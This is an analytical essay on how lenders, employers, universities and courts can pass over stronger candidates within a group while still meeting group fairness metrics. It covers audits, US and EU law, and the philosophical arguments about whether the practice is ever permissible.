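A trained model may combine hundreds of features in a calculation that nobody can read as a list of reasons, so outsiders usually judge it by statistics about each group. Most cherry-picking doesn't show up in those statistics, and the main American and European laws don't require anyone to check how a model ranks people within a group.

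### What a table of errors can show

Suppose 400 people from one group apply for loans. Half have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.3 chance, so the base rate of repayment is 60%. The table shows the expected results of four ways to choose 200 of the applicants for loans.

| The bank lends to | Selected, repay | Selected, default | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default | Precision |
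|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 stronger applicants | 180 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 90% |
| The 200 weaker applicants | 60 | 140 | 180 | 20 | 30% |
| 150 stronger and 50 weaker | 150 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 75% |
| The top 200 on a less accurate score | 150 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 75% |

Lending to the 200 weaker applicants is the extreme form of within-group unfairness, and it is detectable because precision is only half the base rate. If a score ranks applicants correctly and the lender approves everyone above a threshold, precision can't fall below the base rate. In a large group, precision clearly below the base rate therefore means that the decision rule or the score has the order badly wrong.

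Lending to 150 stronger and 50 weaker applicants leaves no such trace. The bank turns away 50 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying in favour of 50 with a 0.3 chance, but precision is still well above the base rate. The last row shows a bank with less information, which gives 200 people a score of 0.75 and the other 200 a score of 0.45, and lends to everyone with 0.75. This bank's score is calibrated and it applies its threshold honestly, yet its table of errors is identical to the first bank's.

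Suppose one bank has detailed records on group A and cherry-picks there, but has poor records on group B and uses the honest threshold. The following figures are the same for both groups. The bank selects 50% of applicants, including 62.5% of those who would repay and 31% of those who would default. Of the people it selects, 75% repay, and 45% of the people it rejects would have repaid. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, equal precision and sufficiency all hold exactly, so an audit based on these rules would find nothing wrong.

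The same ambiguity arises whenever the people selected repay more often than the people rejected would have, that is, whenever precision is above the base rate. An auditor could give everyone selected the same score, equal to that group's repayment rate, and give everyone rejected a score equal to the rate at which that group would have repaid. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off between them reproduces every decision. The table of errors is therefore consistent with an honest threshold on a crude score.

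Adding more group measures doesn't help because these measures can be calculated from each group's table of errors, as Favier and Calders point out. To show that the bank could have done better in group A, an auditor has to know how accurately anyone could predict repayment in that group.

### Missing outcomes and unknown chances

A real bank sees only the first two columns of figures in the table. If it lends to the 200 weaker applicants, it learns that 60 of them repaid, and it may conclude that the group is a bad risk. It never learns that 180 of the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can't calculate the base rate, and even the extreme form isn't visible. If the bank then trains a new model on its own loans, the data contain none of the group's best borrowers.

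Employers and universities don't see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and courts see who reoffends only among the people they release. A lender can sometimes find out whether a rejected applicant repaid a different lender, but not everyone gets another loan, and the terms may differ.

Even complete records would show only whether each person repaid, not how likely they were to repay. If the bank lends to Dana, who has a 0.5 chance of repaying, instead of Clara, who has a 0.8 chance, Dana's repayment or default doesn't prove whether the bank chose well. An auditor has to compare many people like Clara with many like Dana. With about 36 of each, a standard statistical test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If their chances of repaying were 0.55 and 0.50, the auditor would need about 1,560 of each for the same chance of detecting it. Small errors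 in ranking applicants are therefore very hard to prove, although they also do less harm.

Auditors can't settle the matter from the model's scores either, because training may have put Dana's score above Clara's. An operator who controls what auditors see can also deliberately mislead them.

### What would reveal the fault

An auditor who can see individual scores and decisions can start by checking whether anyone selected scored lower than a rejected member of the same group. If so, the rule is putting people in the wrong order by its own standard. This check detects upper-bound thresholds and lotteries. In group A, it would find 50 stronger applicants rejected and 50 weaker ones selected, which makes 2,500 misordered pairs.

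The auditor can test the scores themselves by training a second model on the same data without the fairness term and comparing the two rankings within each group. A difference justifies further investigation but doesn't prove a fault, because standard bias-correction methods often reorder people within groups and the uncorrected order may have been biased. The comparison also identifies the people whose outcomes would be most informative.

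The best evidence comes from accepting a random sample of the people the model would reject and recording what happens. Suppose the bank lends to 80 of the 200 people in group A it would have turned away. The auditor sorts everyone by the second model's score, and the expected results are as follows.

| Score without the fairness term | Selected by the bank | Repaid | Sampled from those rejected | Repaid |
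|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 135 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 60 | 18 |

Sorting people by score shows a fault that the overall averages do not. Of the 20 high-scoring people in the sample, 18 repaid, while only 15 of the 50 low-scoring people the bank selected did. Overall, 45% of the sample repaid, compared with 75% of the people the bank selected, so the averages alone suggest that the bank chose well.

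A small random sample of rejected people is enough to detect the extreme form, even without a second model. In the third population that Baumann and colleagues simulated, the bank rejected about 245 of the 2,000 people in the smaller group. Precision was 0.56 and the base rate was 0.60, a gap that is easy to overlook, but these figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the people rejected would have repaid. If the bank lent to 50 of them at random, about 44 would repay, compared with 28 of every 50 people it selected.

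Sampling costs money when most of the people rejected really are bad risks, and a court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random. Where courts randomly assign cases to judges, researchers can instead compare the defendants of strict and lenient judges.

### What disclosure gives a regulator

A regulator that can see how a firm built its model doesn't need to be able to read the firm's model itself. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this helps, using a mathematical model of hiring and similar decisions. In their model, prejudiced firms give less weight to the output of workers from a disadvantaged group. The regulator doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which characteristics of applicants predict good work. It can only decide which characteristics firms may use.

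The regulator therefore faces a trade-off. If it allows more characteristics, honest firms predict better, but prejudiced firms have more ways to guess who belongs to the disadvantaged group. The researchers proved that once the regulator bans group membership as an input, a prejudiced firm will want to use every other characteristic, including those it considers irrelevant to the work. Because the regulator has to set one list of permitted characteristics for all firms, some discrimination remains as long as prejudice is strong enough to change how firms rank applicants.

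The result changes if firms use algorithms and disclose the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator then learns which characteristics predict good work for each firm, allows only those, and bans the use of group membership. Discrimination falls to zero because prejudiced firms choose the same applicants as honest ones. If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator is no better off than with human decision makers. It can see that a firm uses a characteristic, but not whether the characteristic predicts good work or only helps to keep a group out.

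These theorems are about discrimination between groups, but the reasoning also applies within a group. If a regulator sees only a hiring rule that favours long hair, it can't tell whether hair length predicts good work among women. It could check if it had the training data. In the earlier example, it would find that experience predicts who gets hired and hair length doesn't.

Rambachan and colleagues assume that disclosure reveals the true relationship between characteristics and outcomes. In practice it would achieve less, because a bank usually has no outcome data for the people it rejected, and a regulator that receives the bank's data learns only what the bank knows.

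They also assume that the regulator and the firms agree on which outcome matters. They mention a health care algorithm that predicted the cost of treating patients instead of how ill they were, and so produced large racial disparities. Within a racial group, a provider could likewise rank patients correctly by cost but wrongly by medical need. Full disclosure would reveal which outcome was chosen, but not whether it was the right one.

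Another of their results supports Favier and Calders' advice to leave fairness out of training and apply it through the cut-offs. If a firm is free to use separate cut-offs but puts a fairness term into training instead, an auditor can reasonably ask why.

### A balanced result is no defence in American law

The American case closest to this problem is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided under the federal ban on discrimination at work, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A Connecticut state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam before it considered them further. It apparently set the pass mark at 65 to reduce the gap between Black and white candidates, but a large gap remained.

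| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted in the end | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. About a month before the trial, the state made its promotions, and Black candidates did better overall than white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

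The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race or sex, and the majority held that an employer can't justify discrimination against some employees by treating other members of their group well. The state therefore had to show that the exam measured skills relevant to the job. The majority cited an earlier case, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*, in which a company refused to employ women with preschool children. Women made up 75% to 80% of its hires for the job, but this did not excuse the rule.

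The four employees' complaint resembled that of a strong candidate who loses to a weaker one from the same group, since their employer pointed to the success of other Black candidates. But their claim still depended on a difference between groups. They relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it excludes far more members of one group and isn't related to the job. Black candidates' pass rate on the exam was 68% of white candidates' rate. Justice Powell argued in his dissent that disparate impact requires an impact on a group. The majority kept this requirement but applied it to the exam instead of the final result.

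*Teal* would therefore help some victims of cherry-picking but not others. Suppose a screening model rejects a large share of strong Black candidates, and a recruiter later balances the numbers by adding weaker ones. The candidates rejected at the first step could challenge the model even though the final result is balanced. But if a single model selects equal shares of both groups and passes over stronger candidates for weaker ones in one of them, no step shows a difference in selection rates, so the strong candidates it rejects have no disparate-impact claim.

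#### When the rule itself depends on sex or race

A woman passed over for a lower-scoring woman might have a better claim if she compares herself with a man. Suppose an employer rejects women who score above 0.84 but hires men with the same scores. The employer is treating high-scoring women worse than high-scoring men, as the company in *Phillips* treated mothers of young children worse than fathers of young children. American law calls this disparate treatment. *Phillips* did not involve an algorithm, so the comparison is an analogy, but an explicit upper cutoff for women alone would be hard to defend.

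However, the law would prohibit the separate threshold but not the wrong order. Since 1991, Title VII has also banned different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. This ban covers the ordinary method of lowering the cut-off for one group, which keeps its members in the right order. An employer that wants a balanced workforce therefore has a reason to choose a group-blind method, such as the one that favoured long hair. The experienced short-haired women whom that method rejected would struggle to bring a claim, because it raised the hiring rate for women as a whole.

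#### Federal enforcement in 2026

Disparate-impact cases can produce some of the evidence needed to audit how a model ranks people within a group. Once a plaintiff shows a large enough difference between groups, the employer has to show that its test relates to job performance. If the employer responds with data on whether people with higher scores do better work, an expert could check whether this holds within each group. But the employer doesn't have to produce anything until someone shows this difference, and the worst cherry-picking models may not have one.

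Federal agencies now uncover fewer of these cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Individuals can still sue, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But they have to sue without the help of the agency's investigators, and a rejected applicant rarely has access to anyone's scores.

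### What New York City's audits report

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor examine certain automated hiring and promotion tools every year. The city's detailed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), took effect in July 2023. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

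For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The employer publishes these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

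None of these figures depends on who is selected within a group. In the rule's example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, so the selection rate is 40%. The rate would be the same whether the employer interviewed the 40 best candidates or the 40 worst. If the employer shuffled the scores among Hispanic women at random, every figure in the audit would stay the same.

The rule doesn't require auditors to collect data on job performance, so they can't check whether people are ranked in the right order. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audits "disparate impact audits" instead of "bias audits", the law's term, because they measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender.

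Employers had published at least 116 of these audits by early November 2024, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handles complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they still wouldn't show the order within groups.

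### European equality law

EU law makes a similar distinction to American law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. An upper score limit applied only to women would probably count as direct discrimination, since a man with the same score would be selected. A rule that selects men and women at equal rates but ranks the women in the wrong order would be much harder to challenge.

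The EU's Court of Justice has accepted a comparison within a protected group. In *VL v Szpital Kliniczny* (2021), a Polish hospital paid an allowance to disabled employees who handed in their disability certificates after a certain date, but not to those who had done so earlier. The Court held that treating some disabled workers worse than others can be discrimination, even if the employer has not favoured people without disabilities over people with them.

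This goes further than *Teal*, where the claim depended on a difference between Black and white candidates. But the Court still required a link between the unequal treatment and disability. If a model rejects a woman because it underestimates her chance of repaying a loan, the error may have nothing to do with her sex. The ruling would be more useful if a model systematically underestimated people with one kind of disability and so ranked them below weaker candidates with a different kind.

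In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU equality law doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else or what criteria it used. A refusal to give any information can count as evidence of discrimination, but the applicant needs other evidence too.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators much better access than these laws give individuals. It classes as high-risk most systems that select job applicants, decide on university admissions or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also keep technical documentation, including accuracy figures for specific groups of people, and build the systems to record events automatically. Enforcement authorities can inspect the documentation, the training and testing data and, in some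 circumstances, the source code.

This is close to the full disclosure that Rambachan and colleagues recommend. An authority could use it to train a second model without the fairness term and compare how the two models rank people within each group. It would also need the decisions made by the bank or employer, because they may set the cut-offs themselves. But the Act doesn't require providers or authorities to check the order within groups. Accuracy figures for each group have the same weakness as any table of errors.

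Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those for hiring, admissions and credit to December 2027 at the latest. Even with full access, an authority would usually have outcomes only for the people a firm selected, because the Act doesn't require firms to test a random sample of those they reject.

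## Is it ever morally permissible?

Most cherry-picking is legal, but a firm can still wrong people by doing it. Choosing people because they are likely to fail is very hard to defend. Lotteries are harder to judge, and so are rules that favour someone whose low score reflects past injustice, because writers disagree about what a decision maker owes the stronger candidate.

### What can the rejected candidate complain about?

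In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) defend the "Like Cases Maxim", which requires treating similar cases similarly and different cases differently, as a necessary condition of a just procedure. A lottery that accepts one of two identical applicants seems to violate the maxim, unless giving both the same chance counts as the same treatment. An upper-bound threshold satisfies it. A bank that rejects everyone with a score above 0.84 treats all applicants with 0.9 alike and treats them differently from applicants with 0.5, but the maxim doesn't determine which of these two groups should get loans.

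The case against cherry-picking therefore needs a second premise, which is Favier and Calders's claim that the stronger of two people in a group "better deserves" to be selected. Treating other members of the group well doesn't answer the complaint of a stronger candidate who was passed over, much as a balanced final result was no defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

The strength of the complaint depends on what the candidate lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints that compare a person's treatment with someone else's from complaints that a person got less than they were due. In the university example, women with a 60% chance of graduating would have missed out even without the precision rule, so they can complain only that places went to women with no chance. The two excellent borrowers whom a bank rejects to meet an equal-precision rule have a further complaint,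 because the bank would have lent to them without the rule.

Favier and Calders also object that the model selects people solely to satisfy a fairness constraint. The university in their example replies that it still gives the women an opportunity and isn't to blame if they fail. A better reply is that affirmative action also selects people partly to change a group's numbers. But affirmative action with a lower admission standard succeeds when the people it admits do well, while the university's plan works only if the women fail.

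Favier and Calders' last objection is that weak selections feed stereotypes, but this is uncertain. Under both of the university's plans, 75% of the admitted women graduate, so a prejudiced colleague who looks only at the graduation rate sees no difference. Cherry-picking could still do more damage, because it produces 90 women graduates instead of 150 and its failures are more noticeable. Favier and Calders offer only an imagined case, so we would need evidence to know whether it changes anyone's beliefs.

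### What the college example proves

Supporters of individual fairness appeal to cases like that of a college that vets majority applicants but admits minority applicants by lottery. Fleisher agrees that the college acts unfairly, but doesn't think this shows that fairness means treating similar people similarly.

The example proves that equal selection rates aren't enough for fairness, but not that similar treatment is enough. Fleisher describes a system that rejects every applicant to a college, and another that raises every defendant's risk score by the same unjustified amount. Both treat similar people similarly and put no one in the wrong order, yet they give people good reason to complain. A rule can therefore be unfair without cherry-picking.

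The example also leaves open who counts as similar. Fleisher compares two colleges whose models use race. One model learns to prefer white applicants by copying the admissions committee's past decisions. This preference predicts success accurately because racism at the college and in the job market holds Black students back. The other model adds points to Black applicants' test scores to account for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Both models could satisfy the formal definition of individual fairness. Anyone who prefers the second must first decide which uses of race are fair. Similarly, a ban on cherry-picking means little until someone decides which outcome should justify selection.

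The college in the original example commits two faults. It draws lots, and it takes more care over one group than the other. If it drew lots for everyone, only the first fault would remain. The unequal care is easier to condemn because the objection to it doesn't depend on any view about who deserves a place.

Fleisher still thinks that a clear failure to treat similar people similarly is evidence of unfairness, and recommends checking for it alongside group measures.

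### When a higher score gives no stronger claim

A predicted probability estimates what someone will do based on what similar people did, and it doesn't measure what that person deserves. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) uses "desert" broadly, for anything that can justify unequal outcomes, including need, responsibility and contribution. A person's probability of repaying a loan is not obviously any of these.

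This argument permits less cherry-picking than it seems to. If need should decide who gets a treatment, a hospital that chooses the neediest patients isn't cherry-picking, and a critic who objects that other patients are more likely to recover has measured the wrong outcome. A lender can have a good reason to prefer applicants who are likely to repay, even if they don't deserve loans more than others do. But the reason is then the lender's own interest, and it is less obvious that passing over a strong applicant wrongs that applicant.

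It's also doubtful that a slightly higher score always gives someone a stronger claim. In one of Fleisher's examples, Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and admission test score, 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. Fleisher argues that the committee can reasonably remain undecided, because values such as community and intellectual achievement can't be converted into a common unit. If so, Claire's higher score doesn't give her a claim to the place.

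A lender who cares only about repayment can rank applicants by their chance of repaying, and a chance of 0.52 is better than 0.50. But tossing a coin between those two applicants lowers the expected number of repaid loans by only 0.01, compared with 0.3 when the chances are 0.9 and 0.3. Models usually can't reliably tell 0.52 from 0.50. Even when a difference is reliable, facts alone don't settle how large it must be to give the stronger applicant a claim to the loan.

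### Is it wrong to decide arbitrarily?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by a lender or employer usually wrongs no one. By "arbitrary" they mean that the decision doesn't serve the decision maker's own aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rejected applicants would have to argue that she wrongs them by serving her own interests badly, and Creel and Hellman don't think applicants have a right to have her serve those interests well. Applicants may have a complaint if another right is involved, for example if the manager advertised different criteria and people relied on them, though Creel and Hellman are unsure that even this is enough.

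One mistake doesn't make a selection method arbitrary, since every method makes some. To prove that a lender's method is arbitrary, a rejected borrower has to show that another method would have served the lender better across all its decisions.

Under this definition, a bank that rejects its best applicants because that is the most profitable way to satisfy equal precision isn't acting arbitrarily, since no permitted rule would earn it more, but a bank that ranks people in the wrong order because it uses a needlessly bad model is. Yet the strong applicants rejected by the first bank seem to have at least as much to complain about. Fleisher notes that on many accounts, fairness requires a justification that the person affected couldn't reasonably reject. "You were too likely to repay" is unlikely to meet that standard. This is a disagreement of principle about whether lenders owe applicants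 a justification at all or only have to respect their other rights.

Creel and Hellman object when the same people are shut out across a whole sector. They cite a report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening provider, HireVue. If many employers rely on one model, a person it misjudges can lose access to a large share of available jobs, even if the model meets the usual fairness rules. That harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A rule that serves the firms' aims has a weak justification, but Creel and Hellman think it can shut people out in the same troubling way.

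An equal-precision law would apply to every bank, so it could produce this kind of exclusion. Suppose three banks use the same scores and the same rule, and each rejects the 200 highest-scoring people in a group of 2,000. All three then reject the same 200 people. If each bank instead rejected 200 of the 2,000 independently at random, only about two people would be rejected by all three.

Creel and Hellman propose breaking up this uniformity, for example by adding randomness to the algorithms. Each bank would then sometimes choose a weaker applicant over a stronger one, but fewer people would be rejected by every bank. Someone who thinks every stronger applicant has a claim against every bank will reject this tradeoff.

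### A cherry-picking rule can treat groups equally

Loi and colleagues propose a principle of fair equality of chances, under which people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whichever socially salient group they belong to. A group is socially salient if membership matters in many areas of social life, as with race or gender.

They illustrate the problem with an algorithm that grades the papers of 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. It gives an A to 3 Buddhists and 300 Muslims, and a B to everyone else. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did. If a paper's quality justifies its grade, the grading is unfair, because Buddhists and Muslims who wrote equally good papers have very different chances of an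 A.

A cherry-picking rule can satisfy this principle. Suppose a loan is justified by the person actually repaying it. If loans are worth the same to everyone who repays, and likewise to everyone who defaults, the principle amounts to equalised odds. A bank can satisfy equalised odds exactly while cherry-picking in one group and applying an ordinary threshold to a crude score in the other. If instead the loan is justified by the person's chance of repaying, a bank that rejects people with a chance above 0.84 in only one group breaks the principle, because two people with a chance of 0.9 get different decisions depending on their group. But a bank that lends only to the half of applicants least likely to repay, using the same cut-off for everyone, satisfies it.

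The principle permits cherry-picking because it compares only people who are equal, and cherry-picking involves people who are not. Loi and colleagues intend the principle to cover only part of morality. They distinguish unjust outcomes from the unfair distribution of those outcomes between groups. If a procedure's mistakes fall mainly on people born on odd days of the month, those people may suffer injustice, but the procedure isn't unfair to a group in the relevant sense. The same is true when a bank rejects strong applicants, unless most of them belong to a salient smaller group, such as immigrant women.

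*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, adds a two-part test that closes much of this gap. Since real systems never distribute benefits perfectly, the test is whether a system comes close to the ideal distribution among individuals, and whether its departures from that ideal fall unfairly on some groups. If the ideal is that people who would repay get loans, lending to the weakest half fails the first part. A rule that puts only a few similar people in the wrong order might pass it.

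Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness are not fundamentally in conflict, although cherry-picking may seem to prove that being fair to groups means being unfair to individuals. Demographic parity and equal opportunity fit his view because they never force a decision maker to pass over a group's stronger members. Equal precision sometimes does, at least for a bank that also wants to maximize profit.

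### Does a fair aim justify the means?

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that a fairness measure can reflect a sound moral aim but fail to achieve that aim when an algorithm enforces the measure. They judge a decision by how it affects the person. They assume that a loan helps someone who repays it and harms someone who defaults, so a bank that lends to a likely defaulter instead of a likely repayer may harm both.

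Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that indirect discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. Harm is a reason against a decision rule that causes it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Thomsen denies that unequal rates are bad in themselves, because a decision maker can equalise them by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

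The earlier lending example, with ten applicants in a small group and 120 good applicants in a large one, shows how the objection applies to cherry-picking.

| Policy | Loans in the small group | Loans in the large group | Expected to repay | Expected to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | the 7 strongest | 120 | 53 | 74 |
| Equal precision, with cherry-picking | the 8 weakest | 120 | 51 | 77 |
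| Equal precision, with ordinary thresholds | all 10 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Compared with having no fairness rule, cherry-picking changes nothing for the large group. The small group gets one more loan, but about two more of its borrowers default and one fewer repays. This is close to pure levelling down, and it counts against the rule as well as the bank.

If the law requires equal precision, the bank has to choose between the last two rows. Cherry-picking then produces 26 more repaid loans and 52 more defaults than the alternative. If only the effects on borrowers count, cherry-picking is better when a default hurts a borrower less than half as much as a repaid loan helps one. A harm-based view can therefore permit cherry-picking, depending on the factual question of how much defaults hurt. Someone who thinks the two best applicants have a claim that benefits to other people can't cancel will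 object either way.

### Five cases

#### Choosing people who are sure to fail

The university that admits women because they will drop out acts wrongly according to nearly every argument above. The difference between a 60% chance and no chance is substantial, and the women it admits are likely to lose time and money. Creel and Hellman's view is the most lenient, since they doubt that applicants have a general right to sensible selection, but even then a university may wrong applicants who relied on its published criteria.

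The university's best defence is that its staff can't cope with 100 more students. That is a reason to ask for a different fairness rule or to raise precision for men, but not to prefer women who can't graduate. No plausible new fact would give the university a reason to do that.

#### An optimiser that nobody checked

A training algorithm might find the same plan by itself. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, report Binns's point that one may see discrimination as wrong only when it is intentional, and a model has no intentions. On Thomsen's account, however, the harm to the rejected women is what matters, and it is the same whether a person or an algorithm devised the plan.

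The lack of intent does affect who is to blame. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that people who rely on algorithms have a duty to avoid "doxastic negligence", or forming beliefs too early and acting on very uncertain evidence. A developer who concludes from equal precision that the model is fair is negligent in this way.

The strongest reply is that ordinary audits can't reveal most cherry-picking, so even a careful developer might miss it. This is a reasonable excuse if the cause is an unsuspected gap in the data. It is weaker under equal precision, because a bank with good estimates can work out beforehand whether the best rule has an upper bound. Favier and Calders warn that people could also defend such a model as "theoretically optimal". A university that knows its model cherry-picks and keeps using it is in the same moral position as one that chose to cherry-pick.

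#### A lottery under equalised odds

Under the lottery in the earlier calculation, good applicants in group A still had a much better chance of a loan than bad ones, but 30 good borrowers lost loans they would otherwise have received. Creel and Hellman point out that people often regard lotteries as a model of fairness. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach explain that a coin toss can be fair because there is no right result independent of the toss, so fairness requires only a fair procedure. Lending is different because the bank has evidence about who will repay.

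Weerts and colleagues discuss three objections to such lotteries: decisions should rest on reasons, similar people should be treated consistently, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a random result. These objections carry more weight as the stakes rise. The bank can answer them in part by drawing lots only among borderline applicants. But the model may be wrong about who is borderline, and the method doesn't limit how many people count as borderline, which in the extreme could include a whole group.

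Who gains from the lottery also matters. If a hospital detects disease less accurately in one group, making its diagnoses worse in the other helps no one. But when an employer has a fixed number of interviews, a place that one group loses can go to the other, and Weerts and colleagues think past injustice might justify this shift. The bank's lottery is more like the hospital case, since group B gets no extra loans.

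Hardt and colleagues argued in defence that the lost business gives the bank a reason to collect better data on group B. Whether the bank would do so, and how soon, is a factual question. Even if it would, someone could object on principle to disadvantaging 30 good borrowers to create that incentive.

#### Reordering people to correct a biased score

Goethals and colleagues' theorem shows that when a score underrates some members of a group, changing the order in which it ranks them can be the only way to treat them correctly. Favier and Calders define cherry-picking by people's true chances instead of their scores, so this change doesn't count as cherry-picking and in principle needs no excuse. The dispute is about who has been underrated and by how much.

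Good intentions don't settle that dispute. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that often causes no symptoms in one group, so doctors miss many cases. Demographic parity would require treating more members of that group, but without evidence about which of them are ill, the extra treatment could go to people who don't have the disease and expose them to severe side effects. They also point out that if biased managers lower every woman's appraisal by about the same amount, a lower cut-off for women is enough to correct for it. An employer has a reason to change how women are ranked against each other only if the bias affects some women more than others.

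The question is harder when a score accurately reflects a risk caused by injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a single mother who can't find affordable childcare near her home or work. The resulting gaps in her career make her a higher credit risk. In their view, a lender that treats her like someone with the same risk but no such history is treating different cases alike. If they are right, it might also be permissible for the lender to favour her over another woman with a slightly better chance of repaying. That goes further than their example, and it would be cherry-picking by the standard of repayment.

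The best reply relies on Weerts and colleagues' assumption that a loan harms a borrower who defaults. A default is no less damaging to a woman because her disadvantage is unfair, so cheaper credit or help with childcare might do more for her than a loan she can't repay. The reply is weaker if her chance of repaying is only slightly lower than the other woman's. It is also weaker for university places, because a university can give a student support that improves her chances. This leaves a disagreement of principle about whether past injustice can strengthen a person's claim to a loan. Weerts and colleagues doubt that developers have the authority to settle such questions alone, and want them to disclose their moral reasoning.

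#### Releasing the most dangerous defendants

In detention, the court selects people for a burden rather than a benefit, which reverses who has a moral complaint. The highest-risk defendants gain from an upper-bound threshold, so they have no complaint. The people wronged are the lower-risk defendants whom the court detains in their place and the victims of any crimes that follow.

Suppose a court detains ten defendants with a 30% risk of reoffending and releases ten from the same group with an 80% risk. It can expect eight of those it releases to reoffend, and seven of those it detains would not have reoffended if released. If it swapped the two sets of people, it could expect three of those released to reoffend, and two of those detained would not have. The court's choice is worse for both public safety and liberty, so on a harm-based view, it is more clearly wrong than the bank's.

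The arguments for leniency are also weaker here. Creel and Hellman limit their claim to fields such as hiring and lending, where nothing specifies the criteria for a decision. A court usually has to apply legal criteria, and a defendant can insist on them. Detained defendants also have a complaint that doesn't depend on any comparison, because a court needs a good reason to lock someone up, and the need to lower a group's precision is not a reason that concerns the defendant.

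One can reasonably argue for ignoring differences in risk altogether. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that people see this as fair. By the same reasoning, a court could release everyone charged with a minor offence, whatever their risk scores. This reasoning supports treating high-risk and low-risk defendants alike, but it doesn't support a rule that detains the safer ones and releases the rest.
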